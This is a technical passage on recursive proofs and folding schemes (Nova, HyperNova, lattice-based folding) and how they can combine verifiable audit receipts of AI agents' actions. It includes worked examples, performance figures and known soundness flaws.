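Suppose the operator sorts a day's receipts by agent and sequence number, builds the log in that order, and cuts it into eight equal batches. Each leaf proof applies the audit relation to one batch and outputs a summary. The summary contains the key registry's root $\kappa$, the period $T$, the policy hash $h_P$, the batch's Merkle root, the number of receipts and the number of breaches. It also describes the batch's first and last receipts, so a later merge can check the join between adjacent batches.

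| Proofs | Takes in | Checks | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves 1 to 8 | One batch of receipts, with signatures, keys and underlying data | Signatures, registration, order, hash links and policy within the batch | Summary of one batch |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8 | Two leaf proofs and their summaries | Both proofs pass, $\kappa$, $T$ and $h_P$ agree, and the batches join correctly | Summary of two batches |
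| 1–4 and 5–8 | Two merged proofs and their summaries | The same, for pairs of batches | Summary of four batches |
| 1–8 | The last two merged proofs and their summaries | The same, for the halves of the day | Summary of the whole day |

Let the left batch end with receipt number $s$ of agent $a$, whose hash is $h$. Let the right batch begin with receipt number $s'$ of agent $a'$, which names $q'$ as the previous hash. The batches join correctly if

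$$\big(a' = a,\; s' = s + 1,\; q' = h\big) \quad \text{or} \quad \big(a' > a,\; s' = 1\big).$$

If C2 ends batch 3 and C3 begins batch 4, neither leaf proof can check the link between C2 and C3, but merge 3–4 can. The merge then hashes the two Merkle roots together, adds the counts, and keeps the left batch's first receipt and the right batch's last one.

The auditor verifies the proof for 1–8 and compares its summary with the expected registry, period and policy, and with the root and size of the published log. The auditor also checks that the first receipt of the day is number 1, because no merge can compare it with an earlier receipt.

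### Chain or tree?

An aggregator could instead process the eight batches as a chain, in which each step proves one batch and verifies the proof of all earlier ones. The total work is similar. The waiting time is not. Suppose proving a batch takes 60 seconds and proving one verification takes 3. For 1,000 batches, a chain takes

$$1000 \cdot 60 + 999 \cdot 3 = 62{,}997 \text{ seconds},$$

or 17.5 hours, and extra machines barely help because each step needs the previous proof. A tree makes 999 merges of two verifications each, for 18.3 hours of machine time. With 1,000 machines it finishes in $60 + 10 \cdot 6 = 120$ seconds. The number of rounds grows very slowly: *L2 sequencer proving on weak hardware; parallelization and decentralization*, a forum post about proving on ordinary computers, describes an Ethereum block cut into 5,942 segments, which need one round of proving and 13 rounds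 of joining.

A late leaf is also less disruptive in a tree. If leaf 6 is late, the aggregator can still complete merges 1–2, 3–4, 7–8 and 1–4, which leaves three merges to do when leaf 6 arrives. In a chain, the steps for batches 6, 7 and 8 must wait.

*Post Quantum signature aggregation*, a proposal for Ethereum's votes, where order does not matter, lets any node merge whatever proofs it has received. A bitfield records who signed, so a late vote can be added at any point. This does not work for receipts in sorted order, because each merge must combine neighbouring batches. The operator could instead put late receipts into the next day's log, if the audit's timing rules allow it.

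Chains suit a single agent that acts throughout the day and needs an up-to-date proof after each action. An operator can use both structures by giving each agent a chain and joining the final proofs in a tree.

### Fields that do not match

For years, recursion was more theoretical than practical because the verifier's circuit was too large. If the circuit for checking a proof is larger than the circuit for the original statement, another layer of proof mostly adds work.

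Elliptic curves make this worse because they involve two different primes. The coordinates of points are numbers modulo a prime $p$, while multipliers, such as $a$ in $aP$, are numbers modulo $r$, the number of points. A proof system on the curve proves equations modulo $r$, but its verifier adds points, which requires arithmetic modulo $p$. To express that arithmetic in a circuit modulo $r$, the designer has to split each number into pieces and check every carry, so one multiplication can take dozens or hundreds of equations. A single pairing may take more than a million equations. A curve with $p = r$ would remove the mismatch, but an attacker could then easily recover $a$ from $aP$.

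A cycle of curves solves the problem with two curves whose primes are swapped. A toy cycle consists of

$$y^2 = x^3 + 3 \ \text{ modulo } 7, \qquad y^2 = x^3 + 6 \ \text{ modulo } 13.$$

Counting the "point at infinity", the first curve has 13 points and the second has 7. The verifier for a proof on the first curve calculates modulo 7, which is the arithmetic that circuits on the second curve use, and the same holds with the curves swapped. The prover can therefore alternate between the curves without simulating arithmetic for a different modulus.

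Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza introduced this idea in 2014. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes its use in Pickles, the Mina blockchain's recursion system. One curve of the pair handles the application's circuits, and the other verifies the result and wraps it in a compact proof. The known cycles of curves with pairings need much larger numbers for the same security, so Pickles and similar systems use curves without pairings.

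### Halo's postponed sum

Without pairings, a different step becomes expensive. In SnarkPack, the verifier uses a pairing to check the merged key against a polynomial. Some commitment schemes have no secret $\tau$ and no pairing, so the verifier must compute the merged key itself. With four key points and multipliers $y$ and $y'$, it is

$$G = V_0 + y' V_1 + y V_2 + y y' V_3.$$

For a circuit with a million rows, this sum has about a million terms, far too many to repeat inside every recursive step.

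Halo (Bowe, Grigg and Hopwood, 2019) postpones the sum. The aggregator supplies $G$, and the circuit passes on the claim that $G$ is correct without checking it. This works because $G$ is also a commitment to the polynomial $g(X) = (1 + yX^2)(1 + y'X)$, whose value at any point takes only a few multiplications to compute.

The circuit merges two such claims into one by combining them with a random number $\alpha$, so that $G_1 + \alpha G_2$ should commit to $g_1 + \alpha g_2$. It then picks a random point, computes the polynomial's value there, and checks an opening proof. Checking that opening would normally require another long sum, but the circuit postpones this too, leaving one new claim in place of the two old ones. The final verifier computes a single million-term sum, however many proofs the aggregator combines. Halo needs no trusted setup, but its verifier's work still grows with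 the size of the circuit because of that last sum. Nova and other folding schemes postpone even more of the verification.

### Proofs made from hashes

Many current systems avoid elliptic curves for most of the work. Their proofs, often called STARKs, commit to polynomials with Merkle trees, so the verifier only has to check Merkle paths and do field arithmetic. If the proof system uses a hash function designed for circuits, the verifier's calculations are all in the same field as the circuit's equations. The field can also be small enough for ordinary processors to multiply its elements quickly. One popular choice, KoalaBear, uses the prime $2^{31} - 2^{24} + 1$.

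These proofs take up hundreds of kilobytes, compared with 192 bytes for Groth16, and a recursive verifier has to compute the hashes along many Merkle paths to check one. But they require no trusted setup, and no known quantum attack breaks them.

### From segments to a final small proof

A zkVM can use recursion to prove one long program, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) describes a common design for programs of up to a billion instructions. Succinct's *Recursion* sets out the steps in SP1 Hypercube, the company's current zkVM:

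1. The prover runs the program, cuts the trace into segments, which Succinct calls shards, and proves each one separately.
2. A "normalize" step verifies each segment's proof and replaces it with a proof of uniform shape. This is necessary because segments use different tables, depending on the instructions they contain.
3. A "compress" step verifies three or four proofs at a time and repeats until one is left. With groups of four, 1,000 segments take five rounds.
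4. If the user needs a very short proof, a "shrink" step proves the result again with a hash that works in Groth16's field.
5. A Groth16 circuit verifies the shrunken proof, which gives the final small proof.

The segments also share memory, like the parts of a circuit in Hekaton, so Succinct adds an argument that every read returns the value last written, even if another segment wrote it.

Whether to take the last two steps depends on the audit. Groth16 makes checking cheap on a blockchain, but an ordinary auditor can handle a proof of a few hundred kilobytes. The Groth16 wrapper brings back the trusted setup and the vulnerability to quantum computers. However, an operator that leaves it out may need another way to make the proof zero-knowledge.

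Recursion can take as long as proving the program. At its introduction, ZKsync's Airbender zkVM took about 17 seconds to prove an average Ethereum block on one H100 without recursion and 35 seconds with it. Developers have since reduced the total time by spreading the work across GPUs and improving each stage. SP1 Hypercube proved 99.7% of 954 sampled blocks in under 12 seconds each on 16 RTX 5090 consumer GPUs, according to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*.

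OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom, shows how quickly proving times have fallen recently. On the same 7,200 blocks and 16 GPUs of the same type, the April beta averaged 4.7 seconds per block (Sun (2026), in *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*). The July production version averaged 3.9 seconds. A preview of the next version took 2.4 seconds, or 5.0 on four GPUs, with proofs under 300 kilobytes (Sun (2026), in *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*). Axiom does not recommend the preview for production use.

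OpenVM 2.0 can also include proofs from custom circuits in a proof of an ordinary program, a feature Axiom calls deferrals. An audit could use a fast custom circuit to check signatures and ordinary code for its policy, which changes more often.

### Security at greater depth

Security proofs for recursion weaken quickly with depth, the number of nested proofs. Knowledge soundness means that an extractor can recover the witness from the prover. In a recursive proof, the witness contains other proofs, so the analysis has to treat the first extractor as a prover, extract from it, and repeat this at every level.

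Chiesa, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Security Bounds for Proof-Carrying Data from Straightline Extractors*, show how fast this grows. If extraction turns a prover of size $n$ into an extractor of size $n^c$, then after $d$ levels the extractor's size is

$$n^{c^d}.$$

For $n = 2^{40}$ and $c = 2$, the extractor's size is $2^{80}$ after one level and $2^{160}$ after two. An extractor of size $2^{160}$ could forge most signatures by brute force, so finding valid signatures no longer shows that the aggregator had them. The tree over 1,000 leaves has ten levels of merges, and a chain would have 1,000.

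Practitioners usually choose parameters that make a single SNARK secure and assume the recursive system is equally secure. Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi (2025), in *When Can We Incrementally Prove Computations of Arbitrary Depth?*, note that for most schemes nobody knows whether great depth makes them insecure or whether the proof techniques are too weak to prove them secure. They also show how to turn a scheme secure at depth $d$ into one secure at depth $d^\rho$, so for $\rho = 3$ a scheme secure at depth 10 gives one secure at depth 1,000.

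Chiesa and colleagues found a setting where the loss disappears. It requires a straightline extractor, which recovers the witness just by reading the prover's hash queries and never reruns the prover. Let $\kappa$ be the chance that a prover gets a proof accepted without the extractor finding a witness, let $q$ limit the prover's hash queries, and let $N$ be the number of recursive verifications. Earlier analyses of such systems gave a bound of roughly $N \cdot \kappa_{\text{SNARK}}$, which would cost a tree of about 2,000 proofs 11 bits of security. The new bound is

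$$\kappa_{\text{PCD}}(\lambda, q, N) \le \kappa_{\text{SNARK}}(\lambda, q),$$

with no loss for either depth or size.

### A random function inside a circuit

This theorem doesn't directly cover the hash-based systems in use, because their security proofs model the hash as a random oracle, a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can write down as a program. A recursive prover violates that assumption, since the verifier inside the circuit computes the hash and the prover therefore has to write it out as equations.

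Chiesa and colleagues address the gap with an idealised system in which each proof carries a list of hash queries and answers for the verifier to check directly. These proofs are too long to be useful, but the theorem applies to them. The researchers conjecture that attacks on the real system work no better than attacks on the idealised one. This gives some support to what practitioners assume, but the conjecture remains unproven.

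For curve-based systems, the results rest on other idealised models. *On Composing AGM-Secure Functionalities with Cryptographic Proofs* (Campanelli, Fiore and Pancholi, 2025) proves unbounded-depth recursion secure for systems including Groth16, assuming attackers can only make new curve points by combining ones they already have. *IVC in the Open-and-sign Random Oracle Model* (Maller, Mohnblatt and Zapico, 2025) covers the folding scheme HyperNova on a cycle of curves, using a random oracle that also signs its answers so that a circuit can check them. The construction by Datta and colleagues needs no idealised model, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation far too slow for practical use.

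An attack from 2025 shows that the random-oracle gap can let a verifier accept a false statement. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed that for a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol, and any choice of Fiat–Shamir hash, they could build a circuit with an accepting proof of a false statement. The circuit computes the hash that supplies the verifier's challenges, so an attacker can arrange for the false statement to fit them. Recursive circuits also contain that hash, but they use it to check other proofs. The Schneier on Security post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the affected situations as highly contrived and practical attacks as unlikely to follow from the work.

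As a precaution, the auditor should approve the exact circuit and not accept a replacement from the aggregator. Agreeing on what the circuit computes is not enough, because Khovratovich and colleagues can convert any circuit into one that computes the same function but allows a false proof.

Real zkVMs are more complicated still because they connect many circuits, and each team does this differently. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) asked zkVM teams for a formal argument that their recursion is sound, and its staff later set a deadline of early December 2026. Fast recursion was therefore available well before its security was fully explained.

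### Binding Agent ID: a chain for one agent

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use recursion to link an agent's actions to its program and its owner. The agent's identifier includes a commitment $C_P$ to its program, which the system records on a blockchain. The chain has three stages:

1. The zkVM compares a new image of the operator's face with a stored template. Each is a list of 128 numbers, and the proof shows that their similarity exceeds a threshold without revealing either list.
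2. The next proof verifies the first and shows that the agent's configuration matches the hash on the blockchain.
3. For each turn of the conversation, the zkVM verifies the previous proof, checks data from outside services, runs the agent's code and commits to the new state.

At step $k$, the public input contains the whole previous proof $\pi_{k-1}$ and its public input and output, along with $C_P$ and the verification key. The program first computes

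$$V(vk, C_P, x_{k-1}, y_{k-1}, \pi_{k-1})$$

and stops if the result is 0. An operator therefore can't skip a failed step or swap two turns.

Lin and colleagues tested this with the zkVM RISC Zero on an Apple M1 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Step | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face match | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
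| Turn 1 | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Turn 2 | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Turn 3 | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

According to the paper's appendix, the proof should have a constant size of 150 to 250 kilobytes, but the measured proof grew by about 250 kilobytes at every step. This is probably because the test used RISC Zero's "composite" proofs, which bundle earlier proofs together instead of compressing them. At this rate, a proof of 1,000 turns would be about 250 megabytes and take about 20 seconds to check. RISC Zero also offers compressed proofs, which should keep the size constant but take longer to make.

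Two of the claims fail against a dishonest operator. The zkVM checks a web service's reply using session keys that the agent's side holds, and the design includes no notary, so the operator can forge replies. An operator who has the stored face template can also pass the face match by submitting that template as the new image.

### ZK-DeepSeek: recursion inside one model run

Wang's ZK-DeepSeek uses a tree to prove parts of a single run of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. It cuts each large calculation into segments, proves them separately and merges the proofs with Pickles. The proofs stay between 32 and 36 kilobytes and take about a third of a second to check, whether they cover one segment or a whole component of the model.

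Proving one matrix multiplication for 24 tokens took 204,138 seconds, or 2.4 days, on a workstation's processor. Based on Wang's average times, merging the proofs took less than 1% of this, and about 95% went into proofs about the weights that can be reused in later runs. Wang measured only separate components, so the time needed to prove a full run is unknown. FlashProve is far faster, but each of its proofs is more than 500 times as large.

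### Proofs for delegated work

Agents often hand tasks to other agents, sometimes at another company. o1Labs' *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* proposes including each sub-agent's proof in its parent agent's proof, so that one final proof covers the whole workflow. o1Labs develops the proof system that ZK-DeepSeek uses and is building products for this purpose. The proofs would show that a checkpoint tested every action against an approved policy, but not whether the agent's decisions were good.

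Delegated budgets are a natural use of PCD. Suppose a purchasing agent may spend 1,000 euros and gives a sub-agent at another company a budget of 300. The sub-agent spends 210 and returns a proof that it stayed within its budget and followed the policy. The purchasing agent's compliance predicate verifies that proof, adds the 210 to the agent's own spending and checks that the total is at most 1,000. The other company's receipts can stay private.

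The predicate must also stop the parent from leaving out a sub-agent that overspent. For example, the gateway could sign a receipt for every delegation, and the predicate could require exactly one proof per receipt. A sub-agent that never returns a proof would then prevent the parent from completing its own, so the rules need a deadline after which the parent can report the task as unproven.

o1Labs recommends such proofs only when someone who distrusts the operator needs convincing, the inputs are sensitive and the work is delegated. Its article gives no measurements. On Lin and colleagues' hardware, even a short agent turn took nearly 40 seconds to prove, so a workflow with many small delegations would have to act first and prove its compliance later.

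## Folding: merging statements before proving them

Recursion proves every statement before merging any of them. Mira applies folding to Groth16's verification equations, but folding can also merge statements that have not yet been proven, so that only the last one needs a full proof. Halo postpones one long sum from each verification, and *Nova* (Kothapalli, Setty and Tzialla, 2022) extends this to the whole check.

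### Rank-1 constraint systems

Nova works on rank-1 constraint systems (R1CS), in which, as before, each constraint sets the product of two linear expressions equal to a third. The prover puts all its values into one list $z$, which contains the witness, the public input and the number 1. Three matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ describe the circuit, with one row per constraint, and $z$ is a solution if

$$(Az) \circ (Bz) = Cz,$$

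where $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For the constraint $b(1-b) = 0$ from the payment limit, the row of $A$ picks out $b$, the row of $B$ computes $1 - b$ using the constant 1, and the row of $C$ is all zeros. Two receipts that go through the same checks share the same matrices and differ only in $z$.

Folding is difficult because adding two solutions doesn't produce a third. For example, the constraint $x \cdot x = y$ has the solutions (2, 4) and (3, 9), but their sum, (5, 13), is not a solution because $5^2$ is 25. The difference is the mixed term $2 \cdot 2 \cdot 3 = 12$, which comes from squaring the sum and appears in neither solution. The constant is also wrong, because two solution lists that each end in 1 add up to a list that ends in 2.

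### Nova's relaxed equation

Nova makes room for both problems by adding a number $u$ and an error list $E$ to the equation:

$$(Az) \circ (Bz) = u\,Cz + E.$$

The last entry of $z$ is now $u$ instead of 1. An ordinary solution has $u = 1$ and $E = 0$, so every R1CS statement is also a relaxed R1CS statement.

To fold two statements, the prover takes a random number $r$ and sets $z = z_1 + r z_2$ and $u = u_1 + r u_2$. Multiplying out both sides gives

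$$\begin{aligned}
(Az) \circ (Bz) &= Az_1 \circ Bz_1 + r\,(Az_1 \circ Bz_2 + Az_2 \circ Bz_1) + r^2\, Az_2 \circ Bz_2, \\
u\,Cz &= u_1 Cz_1 + r\,(u_1 Cz_2 + u_2 Cz_1) + r^2\, u_2 Cz_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The new error $E$ has to be the difference between the two lines. The terms without $r$ differ by $E_1$, because the first statement satisfies its own relaxed equation, and the terms in $r^2$ differ by $E_2$ for the same reason. The terms in $r$ differ by the cross term

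$$T = Az_1 \circ Bz_2 + Az_2 \circ Bz_1 - u_1 Cz_2 - u_2 Cz_1.$$

The folded error is therefore $E = E_1 + rT + r^2 E_2$. The folded statement has the same form as the two original statements, so the prover can fold it with a third.

### A fold with small numbers

For the constraint $x \cdot x = y$, the cross term is $T = 2 \cdot 3 + 3 \cdot 2 - 9 - 4 = -1$. With $r = 5$, the fold is:

| | First statement | Second statement | Folded statement |
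|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 2 | 3 | $2 + 5 \cdot 3 = 17$ |
| $y$ | 4 | 9 | $4 + 5 \cdot 9 = 49$ |
| $u$ | 1 | 1 | $1 + 5 \cdot 1 = 6$ |
| $E$ | 0 | 0 | $5 \cdot (-1) = -5$ |

The relaxed equation holds, since $17^2 = 289$ and $6 \cdot 49 - 5 = 294 - 5 = 289$.

Now suppose the prover claims that $3^2$ is 10. The folded $y$ becomes 54, the cross term becomes $-2$ and the error becomes $-10$. The left side is still 289, but the right side is $6 \cdot 54 - 10 = 314$. The check fails because the two sides differ by 25, which is $r^2$ times the difference between the claimed 10 and the correct 9.

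A prover that knew $r$ in advance could hide this by sending a false cross term. With $T = -7$, the error would be $-35$, and $324 - 35 = 289$. The prover must therefore fix $T$ before it learns $r$. As with SnarkPack's cross products, a false statement then passes for at most two of the roughly $2^{255}$ possible values of $r$, whatever $T$ the prover chose.

### Commitments and the folding verifier

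For a real circuit, $z$ and $E$ have as many entries as the circuit has values or constraints, often a million or more. A verifier that had to read them would save nothing, so it works with commitments instead. Nova uses commitments of the form

$$\mathrm{Com}(v) = v_1 G_1 + v_2 G_2 + \dots + v_m G_m,$$

where the $G_i$ are fixed points on an elliptic curve. (An extra random term hides $v$.) Such commitments are additively homomorphic, which means that $\mathrm{Com}(v) + r\,\mathrm{Com}(v') = \mathrm{Com}(v + r v')$. Anyone can therefore fold two committed lists without seeing either of them.

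A fold takes three steps:

1. The prover computes $T$ and sends $\mathrm{Com}(T)$.
2. A hash of both statements and $\mathrm{Com}(T)$ gives $r$.
3. The verifier computes $\mathrm{Com}(E_1) + r\,\mathrm{Com}(T) + r^2\,\mathrm{Com}(E_2)$, and combines the witness commitments, the public inputs and the values of $u$ in the same way as the prover.

The folding verifier doesn't check any constraints, so it will fold two false statements. It guarantees only that if someone later shows a valid witness for the folded statement, the prover had valid witnesses for both originals. This holds because the original witnesses can be computed from folded witnesses for different values of $r$. In the example, $x$ is 17 for $r = 5$ and would be 23 for $r = 7$. Dividing the difference in $x$, which is 6, by the difference in $r$, which is 2, gives back the 3, and then $17 - 5 \cdot 3$ gives the 2. Recovering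 the error lists takes three values of $r$, because their equation contains $r^2$.

Cryptographers also call this approach accumulation. Beal and Fisch use the two terms interchangeably except in formal definitions. An accumulation scheme has a prover that adds a new claim to a running accumulator, a verifier that checks the addition using only the accumulator's short public part, and a decider that checks the full accumulator at the end.

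### A chain of folds and a last SNARK

Nova uses folding to build a chain of steps, like the chain for agent C in the previous section. The circuit for each step checks the next receipt and updates the agent's state. It also runs the folding verifier, which merges the statement "the previous step was correct" into a running statement about all earlier steps. The circuit then outputs a hash of the step number, the first and latest states and the new running statement, and the next step checks that hash. (The circuit can't output the running statement itself, because a statement that contained its predecessor in full would grow at every step.)

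Each step therefore takes much less computation than full recursion. When the second statement is fresh, its error is zero, so the folding verifier multiplies only two curve points by $r$. Kothapalli and colleagues needed about 20,000 constraints for the verifier, 60% of them for those two multiplications. That is less than a seventh of what Halo needs and less than a hundredth of what checking a full SNARK without a trusted setup takes. A step with a million constraints took about a second on a 16-core machine.

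At the end, the prover holds the running statement, the statement about the last step, and a witness for each. Together these are already a valid proof, but it is large (roughly 60 megabytes for steps of a million constraints) and does not hide the private data. The prover therefore makes one ordinary SNARK to show that it knows witnesses that would pass the final check. The SNARK is 8 to 9 kilobytes long and takes about 25 seconds to make. Compressing the proof this way after every 24 steps would double the total proving time, but doing so once a day would add very little.

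In Kothapalli and colleagues' tests, the compressed proof took about twice as long to verify as the uncompressed one. Verification time for both depends on the size of one step, not the number of steps, so an auditor still saves a great deal of time on a long chain. With a different commitment scheme, based on pairings, verification time grows with the logarithm of the step's size.

### The 2023 flaw in Nova's two-curve code

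The Nova paper describes the scheme on a single curve. The software used a cycle of two curves for speed, but this version existed only in the code and had no security proof. In *Revisiting the Nova Proof System on a Cycle of Curves*, Nguyen, Boneh and Setty (2023) found that this version accepted false statements. Setty is one of Nova's designers.

To demonstrate the flaw, they forged a proof about MinRoot, a calculation that is deliberately slow because each round needs the result of the one before. In 116 milliseconds, they produced an accepted proof that they had correctly computed $2^{75}$ rounds. The real calculation would take more than a million years at a billion rounds a second.

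zkSecurity's *The zero-knowledge attack of the year might just have happened* (2023) explains the cause. The circuits on the two curves take turns, and each has to pass its state and running statement to its own next turn. A prover could alter these values on the way, so each circuit publishes a hash of them as a tag. The other circuit carries the tag along unchanged, and the first circuit checks it at its next turn. After the last step there is no next turn, so the final verifier has to check the tags. Nova's proof included an unnecessary extra statement from an earlier step, and the verifier checked a tag in that statement instead of the correct one in the latest statement. This left a value in the final proof that nothing tied to the steps before it.

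The fix removed the extra statement and made the verifier check both tags in the last statement. Nguyen and colleagues proved the corrected version secure, and it is faster than the original. If an audit had relied on the old software, an operator could have fabricated a proof of a spotless record without the receipts. Rerunning the verifier would not have exposed this, because the faulty verifier would have accepted the proof again.

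Nguyen and colleagues also showed that Nova's folding is malleable, meaning that an attacker who has a proof of one statement can construct a proof of a related statement without knowing its witness. An auditor should therefore compare the public inputs with the published log, as with any combined proof, and should not assume that whoever holds a Nova proof made it. A signature from the operator on the proof file would show who made it.

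### Different steps, higher powers and many statements at once

In Nova, every step uses the same circuit. An agent's log may mix payments, emails and hardware quotes, and with a circuit able to handle all of them, the prover would have to do the work of every check at every step. SuperNova instead keeps a separate running statement for each type of step and folds each new statement into the one that matches, so an email requires only the work of the email circuit. *HyperNova* (Kothapalli and Setty) calls this an "a la carte" cost profile. However, the prover has to keep a witness for every type. *KZH-Fold* (Kadianakis, Zapico and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant whose witness does not grow with the number of types, which would make it 64 times smaller for a zkVM with 64 instructions.

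R1CS also allows only one multiplication per constraint. One round of MinRoot needs three such constraints, but only one in a format that allows fifth powers. Folding used to cancel most of this advantage, because higher powers produce more cross terms and the prover must commit to each one. Sangria, an adaptation of Nova to such formats, needs five point multiplications per MinRoot round, while Nova needs six.

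HyperNova avoids the cross terms by using the sum-check protocol, in which a prover proves the sum of a polynomial over all combinations of zeros and ones by fixing one variable at a time. The prover then commits only to its witness, whatever the degree of the constraints. ProtoStar achieves similar efficiency by folding the equations that a simple proof's verifier would check. HyperNova's folding verifier multiplies one curve point, while ProtoStar's multiplies three, but HyperNova's also computes more hashes, and their number grows with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

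HyperNova can fold many statements in one step, which suits a batch of receipts. ProtoStar cannot do this efficiently because the work it requires grows exponentially with the number of statements. *Protogalaxy* (Eagen and Gabizon, 2024) removed this exponential growth. *NeutronNova* (2026) has a small folding verifier and requires work that grows only linearly with the number of statements. Its prover folded a SHA-256 circuit in 91 milliseconds.

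The software library *spartan2 0.9.0* folds many instances of one circuit into a single instance and proves that instance once, without recursion. This would suit a day's receipts of the same form. *nova-snark 0.75.0*, the library for Nova, still lists NeutronNova among its experimental features.

HyperNova also describes a more efficient way to hide the witness. The prover folds in a random statement with a known solution, which masks the real values much as a random term masks a commitment. The prover must also show that it folded correctly without revealing the random statement. The final SNARK then does not need to be zero-knowledge.

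Even when folding takes little computation, an inefficient circuit can make the prover slow. Nexus's first zkVM used folding, but Kothapalli and Setty's *NeutronNova* puts its prover at more than a thousand times slower than Jolt, which did not use folding. The Nexus zkVM used 15,000 constraints per processor cycle because its circuit covered all instructions at once and checked memory with Merkle paths. However, it could prove programs of any length, while Jolt at the time ran out of memory on long ones.

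Folding has worked better for AI models, which repeat a few kinds of operation. *ZKTorch* (2025) breaks a model into basic blocks, proves each one and merges the proofs with a parallel version of Mira. Its proofs were at least three times smaller than those of specialised systems, and it was up to six times as fast as a general-purpose system. It handled every model in a standard industry test suite for small devices.

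### Lattice-based folding

Nova's commitments rely on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could break them. Hashes would resist the attack, but they are not homomorphic. A commitment scheme based on Ajtai's 1996 work resists quantum attack and is homomorphic. Its public key is a random matrix $M$, and the commitment to a list $f$ is $Mf$ modulo a number $q$. The scheme is homomorphic because $M(f_1 + r f_2) = Mf_1 + r\,Mf_2$.

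The commitment is binding only for lists with small entries. In a toy version, $M$ is the single row (3, 5) and $q$ is 17. The list (1, 2) has the commitment $3 + 10 = 13$. The list (10, 0) has the same commitment, since 30 is 13 modulo 17, but (1, 2) is the only list with this commitment whose entries are all between 0 and 2. With a large matrix, many lists with small entries share a commitment, but nobody knows an efficient way to find two that do, even with a quantum computer.

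Folding makes the entries grow. Merging (1, 2) and (2, 1) with $r = 2$ gives (5, 4), which is outside the permitted range. LatticeFold, the first scheme of this type, splits each entry into digits. In base 3, (5, 4) becomes $(2, 1) + 3 \cdot (1, 1)$, and both parts have small entries again. The prover must commit to the parts and show at every fold that their entries are small, which accounts for much of the prover's work.

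Later schemes have reduced that overhead. Neo's commitments take less computation for small values. Committing to a list of single bits takes a thirty-second of the computation needed for 32-bit numbers, according to the announcement published by the cryptology association IACR (2025). This helps with hashes and signatures, whose circuits contain many bits. Neo also works with 64-bit fields, which suit ordinary processors better than the 255-bit fields of elliptic curves. It requires a circuit that repeats the same constraints over parallel data, but *Neo and SuperNeo* (Nguyen and Setty, 2026) removes that restriction.

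Other work has focused on reducing the data per fold. *Cyclo* (Garreta, Lipmaa and colleagues, 2026) lets the accumulator's entries grow slowly instead of shortening them at each fold. Its proofs are about 30 kilobytes, a tenth of the size of those from LatticeFold's successor, but the number of folds is limited, which an operator with an endless stream would have to plan for. *PikkuFold* (Osadnik, 2026) reduces the data per fold to 5.5 kilobytes, not counting the commitments to the new statements, and verification takes milliseconds. The prover sends a short random summary of each list, which the verifier uses to check that the entries are small.

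Speeds are harder to compare. Nethermind's *Latticefold and lattice based operations performance report* notes that its benchmarks ran four times faster on a desktop than on the rented server Nethermind first used.

The final proof and zero-knowledge are the less mature parts of a complete lattice-based audit system. Proofs about values inside Neo's commitments were still very large in 2025, according to a remark by the cryptographer Justin Thaler quoted in *Report on proof systems for signature aggregation*. *Post Quantum signature aggregation* suggests finishing with a hash-based proof instead. As for zero-knowledge, the only version of SuperNeo that hides its witnesses needs a live verifier.

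Hash-based accumulation is the main alternative. WARP, for example, relies only on a hash function, and its prover's work grows linearly with the size of the computation. But each merge has to check Merkle paths inside the circuit, so WARP's folding verifier is larger than a lattice-based one.

### When folding suits an audit

Folding is most useful to a single operator with a long stream of similar records. Suppose each receipt takes 500,000 constraints to check, so a step of one million constraints covers two receipts. An agent with 10,000 receipts a day would need 5,000 steps, which at Nova's measured speed would take about an hour and a half on one 16-core machine. The final SNARK would add 25 seconds. The operator could extend the chain as receipts arrived, and memory use would stay at that of one step. Nova also needs no trusted setup, so changing the policy would not require a new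 ceremony.

The operator can spread the work over many machines by folding in a tree. The machines would have to send each other witnesses of tens of megabytes, but inside one data centre this takes a fraction of a second.

Those witnesses are a serious problem between organisations that do not trust each other. Kadianakis and colleagues report that even the most efficient earlier schemes have accumulators of a megabyte or more, and each aggregator has to receive the accumulator and check it in full before adding to it. An aggregator that skipped the check could fold in a false statement, as with the false 10 above. No one could then make the final proof, or tell from the folded result who had caused the failure. Compressing the accumulator first does not help, because a compressed proof cannot be used in further folds.

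The witnesses also contain the receipts' data, so a contractor that folds sees records it would not see with SnarkPack. This makes folding a poor choice for work delegated between companies.

An early Ethereum report suggested that folding might reduce traffic between aggregators, the computers that combine votes. *Post Quantum signature aggregation*, however, treats transferring witnesses as the main engineering challenge. It proposes cutting each witness into small pieces of equal size, committing to each piece and folding the pieces together, so that only a small witness passes from one merge to the next. Aggregators would still have to find and fetch the pieces of new witnesses.

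KZH-Fold uses a smaller accumulator, which grows with the square root of the computation's size, or more slowly in some variants. In a test with 2,000 hashes, it needed 2,000 times less communication than Nova and its final check was 50 times faster, but its prover took three times as long. It uses pairings and a trusted setup, though the same setup works for every circuit.

In an audit that spans several companies, each operator can fold its own stream and produce one SNARK, and an aggregator can then merge the SNARKs by recursion. The choice of folding software matters because checking the second curve's part of an original two-curve Nova proof inside another circuit would take more than 70 million gates. CycleFold, a technique from the HyperNova paper, leaves only one point multiplication on the second curve and makes that circuit more than ten times smaller.

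## Combining attestations so that quantum computers cannot forge them

A court may need an audit file ten years after the agents acted. Anyone who has a large quantum computer by then can forge both receipts dated 2026 and pairing-based proofs about them. A file stays convincing if the auditor has held it since 2026 or if its hash appears in a timestamped log from that year, as long as nobody had such a computer at the time. But if the court first receives the file from the operator in 2036, with no earlier record of it, the court can't tell whether the operator forged it recently.

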